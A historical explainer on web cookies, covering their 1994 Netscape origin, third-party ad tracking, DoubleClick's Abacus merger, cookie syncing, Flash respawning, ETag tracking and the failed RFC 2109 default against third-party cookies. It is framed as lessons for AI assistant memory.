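# Web cookies, tracking and their regulators: lessons for AI assistant memory

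## What is a cookie, and what was it made for?

A cookie is a short piece of data that a web server gives to a browser, which stores it and sends it back with later requests. The browser company Netscape added cookies to the web in 1994 so that an online shop could keep track of a customer's basket. Within a few years, advertising companies were using them to follow people from site to site. AI assistants now have memory features, which keep information about a user from one conversation for use in later ones. The cookie's history may hold lessons for the people who build and regulate these features.

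### The problem: a protocol without memory

Browsers and servers exchange pages using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). In the web's early years, the browser opened a connection, requested a page, received the response and disconnected. Nothing in the next request linked it to the last one, so the server handled every request as though it were the first from that browser. Engineers call such a protocol stateless. This kept browsers and servers simple to write, and it caused few problems for a library of linked documents, since a server can send page two without a record that the reader opened page one.

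Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the catalogue, adds an item, looks at two more pages and then goes to the checkout. The server receives five requests, mixed in with everyone else's, and has to work out which five belong together and what the customer picked.

### One exchange, header by header

Netscape's solution works through headers, the lines of text that travel with each request and response and that people reading a page normally never see. The original specification, Netscape's *Persistent Client State HTTP Cookies*, illustrates it with the cartoon character Wile E. Coyote, who is shopping for weapons. In this adaptation of its example, the browser starts with a plain request:

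```
GET /catalogue HTTP/1.0
```

The server returns the page and adds a Set-Cookie header:

```
HTTP/1.0 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
Set-Cookie: CUSTOMER=WILE_E_COYOTE; expires=Wednesday, 09-Nov-99 23:12:40 GMT; path=/
```

The browser stores the name, the value and the conditions attached to them. On its next request to the same server it sends back the name and value only:

```
GET /launchers HTTP/1.0
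Cookie: CUSTOMER=WILE_E_COYOTE
```

When the customer chooses a launcher, the server sets a second cookie, and the request for the checkout page carries both:

```
GET /checkout HTTP/1.0
Cookie: CUSTOMER=WILE_E_COYOTE; PART_NUMBER=ROCKET_LAUNCHER_0001
```

The checkout program reads the whole basket from that line. HTTP is still stateless, and the server doesn't need to have kept any record of the visit, because the browser sends the relevant facts with every request.

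The CUSTOMER cookie has an expiry date, so the browser keeps it after the user closes the program. This makes it a persistent cookie. PART_NUMBER has no expiry date, so it is a session cookie, which the browser deletes when the session ends. If the coyote comes back a week later, the shop will recognise him, but his basket will be empty. To preserve the basket, the shop would only have to add an expiry date, and the specification sets no limit on how far away that date can be.

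A cookie's path and domain also determine where the browser sends it. The path limits the cookie to part of a site, so the browser sends a cookie with the path `/ammo` only with requests for pages in that section. The domain determines which servers receive the cookie. By default, only the host that set it does, but a server can widen the scope to its whole domain, so that a cookie for acme.com also reaches anvil.acme.com and shipping.crate.acme.com. One shop cannot read another's cookies, because a server can set cookies only for a domain it belongs to, and the specification includes a rule, based on the number of dots in the name, meant to exclude domains as broad as ".com".

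A single web page can require requests to many servers, each of which can set cookies. If a page on a news site includes an image stored on an advertising company's server, the browser automatically requests the image from that server. The server can include a Set-Cookie header in its response, and the browser will return that cookie whenever it fetches something from the same server again, whichever site the user is visiting. A cookie from the site in the address bar is called a first-party cookie, and one from any other domain is called a third-party cookie.

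Browsers distinguish first parties from third parties by domain name, which only roughly matches ownership. *C is for Cookie* (Eich, 2013), written for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives the example of a site at foo.com that loads some of its content from foocdn.com. The same company runs both, but the browser treats foocdn.com as a third party.

### Netscape, 1994

Lou Montulli was the ninth employee of the company that became Netscape. According to the Taipei Times (2001), he wrote a five-page description of what he called a "persistent client state object" in June 1994, when he was 24. Johnson, in *The Magic Cookie*, says he wrote it in the autumn of 1994. The two dates may refer to different steps, the design and the code, but the sources do not confirm this. The name "cookie" came from "magic cookie", programmers' jargon for data that two programs pass back and forth.

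October 1994 is the better date for the release of the first public browser with cookies. Some histories give September, probably because the company, then still named Mosaic Communications (1994), announced the browser on 12 September and promised a first version for October. On 13 October, Mosaic Communications (1994) offered a public test version for download. History of Information's *Louis Montulli II Invents the HTTP Cookie* reports that this version, 0.9 beta, supported cookies.

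Montulli developed cookies in response to a customer's need. "There wasn't a lot of impetus at first for anyone to solve this," he told Martin Kihn, who interviewed him for the research firm Gartner; he got around to it because Netscape's product team wanted a shopping cart. AdExchanger's *The Magic Cookie, Longtime Enabler of Ad Tech, Dies at 30* identifies the customer as MCI, the American telephone company. That account was written much later, but a message from the time supports it. Franks (1995), a mathematician at Northwestern University, told a developers' mailing list in May 1995 that MCI's shopping area used Netscape's cookies for its baskets, and that he had wondered how the baskets worked until Montulli described the mechanism on the list. The first use outside the laboratory was apparently on Netscape's own website, where History of Information reports that cookies were used to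 check whether visitors had been there before.

### What else could have carried the basket

Developers were already working around the missing memory, mostly by putting the state into the web address, or URL. Microsoft (2014), on its developer blog, describes a 1994 online record shop that rewrote every link on every page to include the contents of the cart. Other sites put an identifying number in the URL. Brian Behlendorf, a developer who had built the login system for the online magazine HotWired, thought such schemes "fatally flawed". Behlendorf (1995) pointed out that people save links and mail them to friends, who then all arrive under the same number. Giving each visitor different URLs also defeats caching, which means keeping a copy of a page nearby so that the network doesn't have to carry it twice.

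Hidden form fields were a similar method. The server writes the state into an invisible part of the page, and the browser submits it with the next click. But the state then belongs to one copy of one page. If the customer presses the back button, the basket reverts to what it was on the earlier page, and a customer who reaches the shop by a different route has no basket at all. Anyone could also edit the field, or the URL, before sending it. When a colleague asked what cookies were for, Montulli (1995) gave the back button as his main argument, saying that with a cookie "there can be no confusion" because the state is not tied to any document. Montulli (1995) gave much the same answer that day to a critic who wanted to use stored documents instead. The critic also found the cookie proposal too complicated, and Montulli replied that it took about 500 lines of C code.

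Sites could use network addresses to recognize visitors without any new mechanism, but addresses identify machines rather than people, and do so unreliably. Many dial-up providers gave a customer a different address for each connection, so one person looked like several. Large online services sent many customers through one shared machine, which made them look like a single visitor. Behlendorf often saw five people arrive at HotWired at once from a single host belonging to Prodigy, one of these services.

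HTTP also had a built-in login. It identified people reliably, but only if they had an account, and few shops would demand a password from someone who was still browsing. Montulli told Kihn it was "ugly" for this reason. Behlendorf, who had tried it, did not consider it a general solution either.

Behlendorf's own proposal is the most interesting of the alternatives because it would have protected users more than the cookie did. The browser, rather than the server, would generate a random 32-character string and send it with each request. The string would change whenever the user restarted the browser or chose to change it. A site could follow a user from page to page during one visit, but the next visit would look like a new person's. Behlendorf acknowledged that a site could not tell fifty people who came once from five people who came ten times. Later that year, Montulli (1995) objected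 to a similar scheme because a bare session number forces the server to hold all the state itself. For a large shop, this means heavy database lookups, and even harder problems when several machines share the work. That was a real burden on servers in 1995. The argument was also about the convenience of sites, and it prevailed partly because Netscape's version was already running in people's browsers.

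Some developers wanted one permanent identifier for each user or browser. Schmidt (1995) argued on the same mailing list that tracking users was better than tracking sessions, and that shopping baskets should be stored on the server. In *Re: Session tracking* (1995), two contributors agreed that nobody should have to carry a separate ID for every store. Montulli had considered a single number and rejected it. The 2001 article reports that he saw it as a privacy nightmare. If every site receives the same number, any two sites can compare records and find the visitors they have in common. With cookies, each site issues its own number, so the numbers do not match.

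### What Montulli said he wanted

Montulli's own account centres on this separation. He told Kihn that the early web developers were loosely libertarian and distrusted government, and that they needed "a mechanism that allowed you to be remembered without being tracked". He had already said in 2001 that cookies were never meant as "a general tracking mechanism".

He made both statements years later, after taking a good deal of blame. Documents from the time partly support him. The specification includes the domain rule, and his message about the back button mentions "a higher degree of privacy" as a benefit of keeping applications on one server apart. But the word "privacy" does not appear in the specification, and preventing tracking was not his only aim. He also wanted a flexible tool that people could use for "things we hadn't thought about". The cookie suited that aim because its design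 did not tie it to shopping baskets or any other purpose.

### Choices that mattered later

The first browsers with cookies accepted them silently. They displayed an icon for an encrypted connection but nothing for a cookie, and Microsoft copied this part of Netscape's system when it built its own browser. Behlendorf (1995) welcomed Montulli's proposal within hours and asked that users be able to erase the identifier at any time or switch the function off. By November, another developer was complaining, in the exchange about session numbers, that no version he had seen gave the user any clue to what it was doing. When one critic wanted the shopping basket to be a document that the user could see and act upon, Netscape's co-founder Marc Andreessen replied that the server could generate such a page at any time, and that there was no reason to burden the browser with new ways for users to interact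 with it. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that people learned about a cookie only what the site that had set it chose to show them.

Accounts differ on how long cookies were meant to last. Eich recalls that they were originally meant to be short-lived because Windows 3.1 had so little usable memory, and that at first they held only what a server could recover when the user logged in again. That may be true of the earliest design, but by April 1995 the proposal in Montulli (1995), *Re: Session tracking*, already included expiry dates and encouraged browsers to keep a dated cookie as long as possible. The specification also warns of a bug in version 1.1 and earlier that stopped some cookies from surviving between sessions, which implies that others did. The default was still cautious, since a cookie without a date vanished at the end of the session, but the server decided whether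 to add a date and the user had no say.

Montulli's proposal calls a cookie's value an "opaque string", which the browser stores and returns without interpreting. The value can be readable, such as a product's name, but a server may instead send a meaningless number and keep all its records about the visitor in its own database under that number. Most of what a user might want to know is then missing from the cookie. In *The Persistence of Cookies*, a 1996 column, Garfinkel argued that cookies could improve privacy if sites stored people's preferences in the cookie itself and kept no central record. He conceded that this took more work than issuing a number, and that nobody looking at a browser's cookie file could tell the two kinds apart.

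Browsers accepted third-party cookies more by default than by choice, because the specification does not distinguish between the page a user asked for and the images that come with it. Montulli's barrier kept one site from reading another's cookies, but it did nothing about a single company whose images appeared on both sites, such as an advertising network, which places images on thousands of sites at once. He told Kihn that third-party cookies were "a problem that I missed", and in 2001 he called them the one "gotcha" in the design. Montulli still writes in *In Defense Of The Cookie* that he always says yes when people ask whether he would create the cookie again.

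## How did cookies come to track people from one site to the next?

Suppose a news site and an online shop both rent space to the same advertising company. Each site's pages instruct the browser to fetch an image from the company's server, ads.example. A reader opens an article about knee surgery. The browser gets the article from news.example and then sends a second request for the advertisement:

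```
GET /banner?slot=17 HTTP/1.0
Host: ads.example
Referer: http://news.example/health/knee-surgery
```

This browser has never contacted ads.example before, so it has no cookie to send. The server makes up a number and returns it with the image:

```
HTTP/1.0 200 OK
Content-Type: image/gif
Set-Cookie: id=7f3a91; expires=Friday, 31-Dec-99 23:59:59 GMT; path=/
```

Two days later the same person searches the shop for a walking stick. The results page also has an advertisement from ads.example, and this time the browser has a cookie for that server:

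```
GET /banner?slot=52 HTTP/1.0
Host: ads.example
Referer: http://shop.example/search?q=walking+stick
Cookie: id=7f3a91
```

The two sites have exchanged nothing, and the person has not clicked on an advertisement. The advertising company nevertheless has a record that covers both sites, and every further page with one of its images adds a line:

| Identifier | Time | Page the browser was loading | Advertisement sent |
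|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a91 | Monday, 08:10 | news.example/health/knee-surgery | Car insurance |
| 7f3a91 | Wednesday, 19:42 | shop.example/search?q=walking+stick | Private clinic |
| 7f3a91 | Wednesday, 19:45 | shop.example/basket | Private clinic |

The third column comes from the Referer header (the misspelling is in the standard), which contains the address of the page that requested the image. From the cookie alone, the company could learn only that the same browser had come back. The header also shows which page the browser was on and, since many sites put search terms into the page address, often what the person typed. The company could learn part of this without the header by giving each site its own image address, as the slot numbers above do.

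*Online Profiling* (2000), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, gives an example of tracking across sites. An invented consumer looks at golf bags on one site, searches for "Hawaii" on a travel site and browses books about golf courses at a bookshop. A week later, a news site shows him an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii. The report also explains that if a site puts the contents of a form, such as a name, into the page address, the advertising company receives those too. Companies also used "web bugs", images one pixel wide in the colour of the background, which trigger the same exchange as an advertisement without the reader noticing.

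### Why the domain rule did not prevent it

The domain rule worked as Netscape had designed it, and the browser sent the ads.example cookie only to ads.example. But the rule took no account of which page caused the request, and web pages could already include images from any server. When two sites both included images from ads.example, the browser contacted that server from each site, and the cookie let the server recognize the same browser over time.

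How much a company could learn therefore depended on how many sites carried its images. From one site it learned little that wasn't already in the site's own logs, but from thousands it could follow much of what a person read. The cookie identified a browser rather than a person, so a family sharing one computer appeared as a single visitor, and someone with a computer at home and another at work appeared as two.

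### DoubleClick and Abacus

DoubleClick, which started in New York in January 1996, became the largest company delivering advertisements to other people's sites. Its revenue rose from $26 million in 1996 to $316.8 million in 1999, according to *Critics aim at DoubleClick* (Kleinbard, 2000). By mid-2000, according to the FTC, DoubleClick was delivering about 1.5 billion advertisements a day and had collected about 100 million profiles.

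For several years DoubleClick promised that these profiles had no names attached. *Complaint and Request for Injunction*, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, filed with the FTC in February 2000, documents the successive versions of the company's privacy policy. In 1997 and 1998, DoubleClick assured people that they would "remain completely anonymous". Then, in June 1999, it agreed to buy Abacus Direct, a company that pooled customer records for mail-order firms. More than 1,050 firms contributed to the pool, which held over 88 million buyer profiles drawn from more than two billion purchases. Kleinbard gives the price as $1.7 billion.

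When the purchase closed in November 1999, DoubleClick published a new policy describing a database called Abacus Online. If someone typed a name and address into a participating site, Abacus would use a "match code" and the DoubleClick cookie to connect them with its other information about that person. Suppose the shop in the example above takes part and the customer fills in an order form. Abacus would then link the customer's name, postal address and history of catalogue purchases to number 7f3a91 and everything already stored under it, including pages the customer read while DoubleClick was still promising anonymity.

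DoubleClick said it would keep medical, financial and sexual information out of the named records, which might have excluded the article on knee surgery. It also promised notice and a chance to refuse. Garfinkel, who in 1996 had seen some potential for privacy in cookies, was unimpressed. DoubleClick had just changed one voluntary policy, and he told Kleinbard that such policies "are subject to change without notice".

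Internet users sued DoubleClick in a federal court in New York on 31 January 2000. InternetNews' *Privacy Advocates Target DoubleClick Network Members* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group, wrote a form email for people to send to the sites in DoubleClick's network. The FTC and two state attorneys general opened inquiries, and several large internet companies distanced themselves from DoubleClick. *Online Ad Agency Gives Up Plan to Sell Data* (Kalish, 2000) also mentions pressure from investors. DoubleClick dropped its plan on 2 March. ClickZ's *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* quotes its chief executive, Kevin O'Connor: "I made a mistake by planning to merge names with anonymous user activity". Kleinbard attributes the statement to the company's president, Kevin Ryan, but the judge who later decided the federal lawsuits attributed it to O'Connor,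 as ClickZ does.

It is unclear whether DoubleClick ever began merging the records. *In re DoubleClick Inc. Privacy Litigation* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Ryan said in February that 50,000 to 100,000 records had already been merged. FTC staff concluded in January 2001 that DoubleClick appeared not to have combined names from Abacus with browsing on its clients' sites. Buchwald dismissed the case even though she assumed, for the sake of argument, that the plaintiffs were right.

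O'Connor's promise covered only names, and only until government and industry agreed on privacy standards. DoubleClick kept recording visits under numbers. Anyone who objected could ask for an "opt-out" cookie on the company's website, which Buchwald considered easy and free. But EPIC had already pointed out that the vast majority of people with a DoubleClick cookie never visited DoubleClick's website, so they never learned that they could refuse. EPIC's argument seems stronger, since the cookie arrived through sites that often did not mention DoubleClick.

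### Matching two companies' numbers

Montulli had rejected a single number for each browser because any two sites could then compare their records. Separate cookies were supposed to prevent this. Say that ads.example has given a browser the number 7f3a91, while a second company, data.example, has given the same browser the number Q52. Neither company can read the other's cookie, but they can agree to exchange numbers and use the browser to do it. When the browser next asks ads.example for an image, the server replies with a redirect, which is an instruction to fetch something from another address, and includes its own number in that address:

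```
HTTP/1.0 302 Found
Location: http://data.example/match?partner=ads&id=7f3a91
```

The browser follows the instruction and, as always, adds the cookie that belongs to the server it is contacting:

```
GET /match?partner=ads&id=7f3a91 HTTP/1.0
Host: data.example
Cookie: id=Q52
```

The second company has now received both numbers in one request and can store them as a pair. From then on, the two companies can exchange their records directly between their servers, without involving the user's browser. Engineers call this cookie syncing. It complies with the domain rule because each cookie still goes only to its own server, and the first company's number travels in the address. Englehardt and Narayanan (2016) included syncing among the 15 types of measurement in their crawl of the million most popular sites.

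### Bringing deleted cookies back

A user could still interrupt the tracking by deleting the cookie. On the next visit, the server would issue a new number and stop adding to the old record. Enough people did this to worry the industry. *Flash Cookies and Privacy* (Soltani, Canty and colleagues, 2009) cites studies in which more than 30% of users deleted first-party cookies every month, so that sites overcounted their visitors and advertisers overpaid. In 2005 the advertising company United Virtualities announced a "backup ID system" for cookies that users had erased, and advertised that no commercial removal program could delete it.

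The backup relied on Flash Player, Adobe's browser plug-in for video and animation. Flash saved its own files on the computer, meant for things like a video's volume setting. These "Flash cookies" could hold 100 kilobytes by default, compared with 4 for an ordinary cookie, and had no expiry date unless the developer set one. The browser did not control them, so deleting cookies left them in place, private browsing did not stop them, and every browser on the computer shared the same ones.

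A site needed only a few lines of code to restore a missing cookie. Soltani's technical follow-up to *Flash Cookies and Privacy II* reproduces the version that the video site Hulu used. The code checks for an ordinary cookie with the visitor's number. If it finds one, it saves a copy in Flash storage. If the cookie is missing, it takes the number from Flash storage and writes it into a new cookie, without the user seeing any of this. Soltani and colleagues called the process "respawning", after the way characters in video games come back to life.

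In 2009, researchers examined the cookies set by the 100 most popular American websites. For each site, they started with an empty browser, visited about ten pages without logging in, and recorded what the site had stored. They found ordinary cookies on 98 sites and Flash cookies on 54. The most common name for a Flash cookie was "volume", with 21 instances, but "userid" followed with 20. On 31 sites, at least one Flash cookie held the same value as an ordinary cookie, and most of these pairs came from advertising networks.

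A matching pair shows that a company could restore a deleted cookie, so the researchers tested by hand whether any did. They visited a site, deleted the ordinary cookies, cleared the browser's cache of stored files, left the Flash data in place and returned to the site. Old numbers reappeared on several sites, including AOL, About.com, Mapquest and Hulu. In another test, they got an opt-out cookie from the measurement company Quantcast and then deleted their cookies. Flash restored the tracking cookie but not the opt-out cookie. Only 4 of the 100 sites mentioned Flash tracking in their privacy policies.

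Soltani and colleagues called this a pilot study, and they captured the survey data on a single day, 27 July 2009. McDonald and Cranor, of Carnegie Mellon University, found less cookie restoration when they tested sites the next summer. They saw Flash restore cookies on 2 of the top 100 sites and on none of 500 random ones, according to MediaPost's *Have Web Sites Cut Back on Flash Cookies*. Adobe paid for part of their work, but the decline is plausible because the 2009 study prompted changes. Soltani (2011) writes in his summary of *Flash Cookies and Privacy II* that Quantcast changed its service almost at once. Quantcast and another tracking company, Clearspring, later settled a lawsuit by promising not to restore cookies through Flash, though the promise did not bind the websites that had used their services.

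One of those websites was Hulu. When Ayenson, Wambach and colleagues (2011) repeated the study under Soltani's supervision, Hulu was restoring cookies with its own code. Across the top 100 sites, the number of Flash cookies had fallen from 281 to 100, and the researchers saw restored cookies only on Hulu and Fox News. But the number of ordinary cookies had risen from 3,602 to 5,675. Third parties set more than 4,900 of these, and Google had cookies on 97 of the 100 sites.

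The study also found a method on Hulu that needed neither Flash nor cookies. A browser keeps copies of files it has already downloaded. When a server sends a file, it can attach a version label called an ETag, and the browser returns the label the next time it needs the file, so that the server can skip the download if nothing has changed. Normally everyone with the same version of a file has the same label. But a server can give each browser a different one:

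```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
ETag: "7f3a91"
```

The browser's next request for that file then contains the number:

```
GET /i.js HTTP/1.1
If-None-Match: "7f3a91"
```

KISSmetrics, an analytics company whose script ran on Hulu, Spotify and many other sites, did this. The method worked even when a user blocked all cookies and turned on private browsing. To avoid being followed between sites, the user would also have had to clear the cache after each one. Sites other than Hulu used the method too. In a crawl of 10,000 popular sites that Stanford researchers had made a week earlier, Soltani found 31 with ETags that matched their cookies. KISSmetrics gave a browser the same number on every customer's site. Its chief executive replied that the company's systems instantly converted that number into a separate one for each customer. Soltani could not inspect those systems, but he had watched a browser send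 the same number, along with the page address, from both Hulu and Spotify. KISSmetrics and Hulu stopped restoring cookies on 29 July 2011, the date of the study.

Deleted cookies were still being restored after the practice was publicized. *The Web Never Forgets*, a 2014 study, found Flash restoring cookies on 107 of the 10,000 most popular sites. It also found companies passing the restored numbers to others through cookie syncing, which could let a company that had never restored a cookie itself connect a user's browsing before and after a deletion.

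*Behavioral Advertising* (Hoofnagle, Soltani and colleagues, 2012) argues that companies chose these techniques because consumers had not heard of them. The measurements cannot establish a motive, though United Virtualities came close to stating one in its announcement. *If You're Going to Track Me, Please Use Cookies*, an essay on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that an industry code should allow companies to track people across sites only with cookies, because users at least have tools to see and delete them. Restored cookies strengthen that case but also expose a gap in it, because the cookies on Hulu were visible and easy to delete, yet deleting them achieved nothing as long as a copy survived elsewhere.

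### How much tracking there is now

The Web Almanac is a yearly report based on the HTTP Archive's automated visits to millions of sites. Its *Privacy* chapter (2025) reports at least one tracker on 75% of desktop pages and 74% of mobile pages, counting only trackers in advertising, analytics and social media. Researchers identified these by comparing the outside servers that each page contacted with a public catalogue of trackers. Google was present on 61% of pages and Facebook on 22%.

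The Web Almanac's *Cookies* chapter (2025) covers the million most popular sites, crawled in July 2025. About 60% of the cookies were third-party, and 78% on the top 1,000 sites. On desktop, half of the third-party cookies had a lifetime of 360 days or more. The most common third-party cookie, present on more than 35% of sites, belongs to doubleclick.net, which Google now owns. The Privacy chapter found that doubleclick.net set cookies on only 20% of desktop sites, probably because that chapter includes many less popular sites, which tend to carry fewer third-party cookies.

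Earlier counts used different methods, so together they do not show a trend. Hoofnagle and colleagues report that EPIC found cookies of any kind on 23 of the top 100 sites in 1997, apparently after checking only their home pages. In 2000 the FTC found third-party cookies on 57% of a random sample of busier sites and on 78% of the most popular ones. Third-party tracking was therefore normal on large sites within six years of the first cookie.

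The 2025 figures show how often tracking is possible more than how often it happens. Not every third-party cookie identifies a person, and browsers store nearly 9% of them separately for each site, so those cookies can't link visits to different sites. The crawler also works from the United States, where sites can often set cookies without asking first, and it uses Chrome, which still accepts third-party cookies by default. Unlike in the example at the start of this section, the Referer header now gives other sites only the page's domain by default, without the article or the search terms. But many trackers now run as scripts inside the page, where they can read the full address and send it themselves.

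## Why did the 1997 standard against third-party cookies fail?

In February 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for cookies. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user had switched them on. The two leading browsers, made by Netscape and Microsoft, continued to accept them by default.

Anyone can take part in the IETF, and its working groups do most of their work on public mailing lists. A participant posts a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, and revises it in response to criticism until the group's chair finds "rough consensus", which does not require unanimity. After a last call for comments, a committee of experienced members, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), decides whether to approve the text. Approved texts appear as numbered RFCs (Requests for Comments).

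Nobody has to obey an RFC. "There's no Internet police," David Kristol, who led the work on cookies, told a reporter in 2001 in the article carried by the Taipei Times. Companies usually follow the standards anyway, because their products have to work with everyone else's. But compatibility didn't require browsers to block third-party cookies, since a browser that accepts them works with every server on the web.

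### The rule on "unverifiable transactions"

By late 1995 there were three proposals for giving HTTP a memory, from Behlendorf, Montulli and Kristol, a researcher at Bell Labs. The HTTP working group was busy with a new version of the protocol, so its chair, Larry Masinter, asked the interested people to form a sub-group and agree on one mechanism. They started in December 1995 and hoped to finish in January. The sub-group grew from three people to eight, including Montulli. At first they liked the idea of a new, simpler mechanism, but it would have had to wait for new browsers and servers, while Netscape's cookies were already in wide use, so they decided to keep cookies and describe them more precisely.

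One participant, the Dutch computer scientist Koen Holtman, warned in December 1995 that companies could agree to place cookies across a network of sites and follow users with them. "Someone is bound to try this trick," he wrote, according to the Taipei Times. In February 1996 the sub-group included a rule against third-party cookies in its first public draft, and Holtman had written almost all of the rule's wording. The sub-group's members knew almost nothing about advertising networks at the time, but Holtman had worked out the danger in theory and persuaded them that Europeans, at least, would object to such tracking.

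The rule depends on whether users can tell where their browser is about to go. In *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the standard usually cited as RFC 2109, Kristol and Montulli (1997) call a transaction verifiable if the user can review the address before the browser uses it. Clicking a link usually qualifies, because browsers display the address when the pointer is over the link. Redirects and images that the browser loads automatically do not qualify.

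In an unverifiable transaction, the browser could exchange cookies with a server only if it had already sent or received a cookie for that server's domain with the page itself. Suppose the article on knee surgery comes with a cookie for the domain .news.example. The browser may then exchange cookies with images.news.example to fetch the photographs, but not with ads.example to fetch the advertisement. The advertisement still appears, but the browser sends no identifying number with the request and ignores any cookie that comes back. The rule would also have stopped cookie syncing, which relies on redirects.

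The standard let browser makers offer a setting that lifted the restriction, "so long as these override options default to 'off'". Kristol (1997) explained on the mailing list that the standard did allow the restricted transactions, "but a user has to take an active step to enable them".

The published wording was stricter than its authors had intended. It barred a site from setting a cookie with its own images if the page itself had come without one. Even the rule's strongest opponents missed this, and Kristol noticed it only when he reread the text some months later.

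RFC 2109 also covered cookies from the site the user had chosen to visit. Browsers had to let users switch cookies off completely, see whether a session was in progress and control which domains could save cookies. A browser was supposed to let users discard all their cookies when it closed. If it instead asked whether to keep them, the default answer was supposed to be "no".

### Seven months of work and seven of waiting

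The text was essentially finished seven months after the sub-group began, but it took another seven to appear. The market changed a great deal in that time:

| Date | The standard | Browsers and advertising |
|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | The sub-group starts work | Netscape dominates, Internet Explorer barely exists, and there are hardly any advertising networks |
| January and February 1996 | The first public draft includes the rule on third-party cookies | DoubleClick incorporates in January |
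| June and July 1996 | The working group holds its last call, and the text is essentially finished | DoubleClick comes up in the group's discussions for the first time, in June |
| October to December 1996 | The IESG asks for changes, then approves the text | Holtman finds that Internet Explorer mishandles the new cookies |
| February 1997 | RFC 2109 appears | Internet Explorer has 20 to 30% of the market, and advertising networks are common |

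Procedure took up much of the second period. The IESG invited comments on 6 August 1996 and sent its own comments on 15 October. It wanted more protection for users, and doubted that reading a page's source code was an adequate way to check where their browser would go. Kristol replied that the group had avoided prescribing how browsers should look. They agreed on compromise wording, and the IESG approved the text on 2 December. The text then waited for the RFC editor until 18 February 1997.

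Kristol knew by the summer of 1996 that the rule would affect an existing business. In *cookies and privacy*, a message to a security mailing list on 15 July, Kristol (1996) wrote that the draft would forbid silently sending cookies the way DoubleClick did. He wasn't certain how DoubleClick's system worked but guessed correctly that it combined cookies with the Referer header. He also conceded that companies could get around the rules, and thought public exposure would be the best deterrent.

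The advertising networks did not know that the IETF was writing a cookie standard, and Kristol later wondered whether the group should have told them. One complaint did arrive in time. In August 1996 a commenter, Paul Grand, objected that the rule would stop websites from using outside companies for advertising and other services, and that "this hurts web commerce". Harald Alvestrand, a member of the IESG, answered that he couldn't see how being unable to track users would hurt such services much. The discussion then stopped for two months.

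### The advertisers' protest

Others objected too late to change the text before publication. On 7 February 1997, Holtman (1997) told a critic from a media company that the last call had been months ago: "you had your chance to make a difference then". After publication, the trade and popular press began covering the subject. On 13 March, DoubleClick's Dwight Merriman wrote to the working group at the suggestion of Kristol, who had spoken to him that day. Kristol (1997) told the list he had not promised Merriman a favourable outcome, but would revise the standard if the group wanted a change.

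Merriman (1997) argued that turning third-party cookies off by default amounted to a ban, "because 99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Advertising networks used cookies to count how many people an advertisement reached, to limit how often each person saw it, and to match advertisements to people's interests. The networks would lose these uses, he wrote, while the largest websites could still do the same things with their own cookies. Small sites that depended on the networks for income might suffer. He also saw little point in treating third parties differently, because an image can appear on a page only with the site's permission, so anyone who trusts the site should be able to trust the companies it works with.

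Merriman gave no evidence for the 99%, but Hedlund (1997), who had taken notes for the sub-group, did not dispute the effect. He replied that it had been the sub-group's "explicit intention" to disallow these cookies unless the user expressly tried to enable them. Both sides therefore expected the default to determine whether these cookies were blocked. A later figure supports this expectation. In 2001 the measurement company WebSideStory reported that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views, though many of those users may not have known that cookies existed.

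Merriman was right that the rule favoured large sites, which could go on building profiles of their own visitors. His argument about trust is weaker, because readers could hardly hold a news site responsible for its choice of advertising company if nothing on the screen showed that the company was there. Two of the four alternatives he proposed would have addressed this with a notice in the browser's status bar. A third was to keep the rule as an option, switched off by default.

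Defenders of the standard underestimated how much it would disrupt advertising. They answered that networks could still choose and deliver advertisements, and that only business models based on tracking people would suffer. But Steve Madere of DejaNews, whose message Hardie (1997) quotes, pointed out that advertisers wanted to show an advertisement three times to each person, which doesn't require knowing who anyone is. A network can use the number that identifies a browser both to count those showings and to record every page on which it encounters that browser, so a rule about sending cookies could not allow one use and forbid the other.

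Microsoft's representative, Yaron Goland, had joined the discussions only around the time of publication. Goland (1997) objected that a protocol should not dictate a program's user interface, and predicted that this one would be "roundly ignored". He quoted Behlendorf, who had also come to doubt the rule. Behlendorf thought that a network address and the information a browser sends about itself would often be enough to build a profile without cookies. He preferred browsers that prompted users before accepting any cookie.

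Masinter ended the discussion after 69 messages in seven days. Most of the working group still supported the default, as did a coalition of consumer and civil liberties organizations. EPIC's *Net Users Urge Standards Group to Protect Privacy* (1997) reproduces the coalition's letter, which was copied to the heads of Microsoft and Netscape. But Holtman had already conceded on 15 March that the default would "of course be revised" if every browser maker implemented something else.

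### Certified cookies

Dan Jaye of Engage, another advertising company, proposed the most promising compromise. A company that wanted to set third-party cookies would first obtain a cryptographic certificate, which is a signed statement that a browser can check. The certificate would state who the company was and what it would do with the information. Independent auditors would verify that the company used the information as stated.

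Users would tell their browsers once which purposes they accepted, for example counting views but not building profiles. When a cookie arrived with a certificate, the browser would check the signature, compare the stated purpose with the user's choices, and then accept the cookie, reject it or ask the user. This scheme could distinguish between uses of cookies, which the rule in RFC 2109 could not. It also relied on auditors, since a browser cannot check what a server does with the information it receives.

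Jaye published a first draft in May 1997. The group wanted to add his system to the cookie standard but keep the default refusal of cookies without a certificate. The system never became part of that standard. Also in May 1997, the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, began work on P3P, a related idea for machine-readable privacy policies.

### Two browsers that read cookies differently

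The standard also had a technical fault. RFC 2109 added new attributes to Netscape's Set-Cookie header, on the assumption that older browsers would ignore them. In October 1996 Holtman tested this assumption. In a simplified version of his test, a shop's server sends this cookie:

```
Set-Cookie: basket="rocket"; Version=1; Max-Age=86400; Path=/
```

Netscape's browser took the first pair, basket, as the cookie's name and value, as the authors had expected. Internet Explorer took the last pair it did not recognize, and so returned this:

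```
Cookie: Max-Age=86400
```

A shop that followed the standard would have received a number of seconds from these customers' browsers instead of the contents of their baskets. Netscape's original specification had not covered the case, so neither company had broken a rule. On 14 February 1997, Masinter decided that the fault was serious enough to replace the text before publication. Kristol had a corrected draft ready on the 17th, but RFC 2109 came out the next day with the fault still in it.

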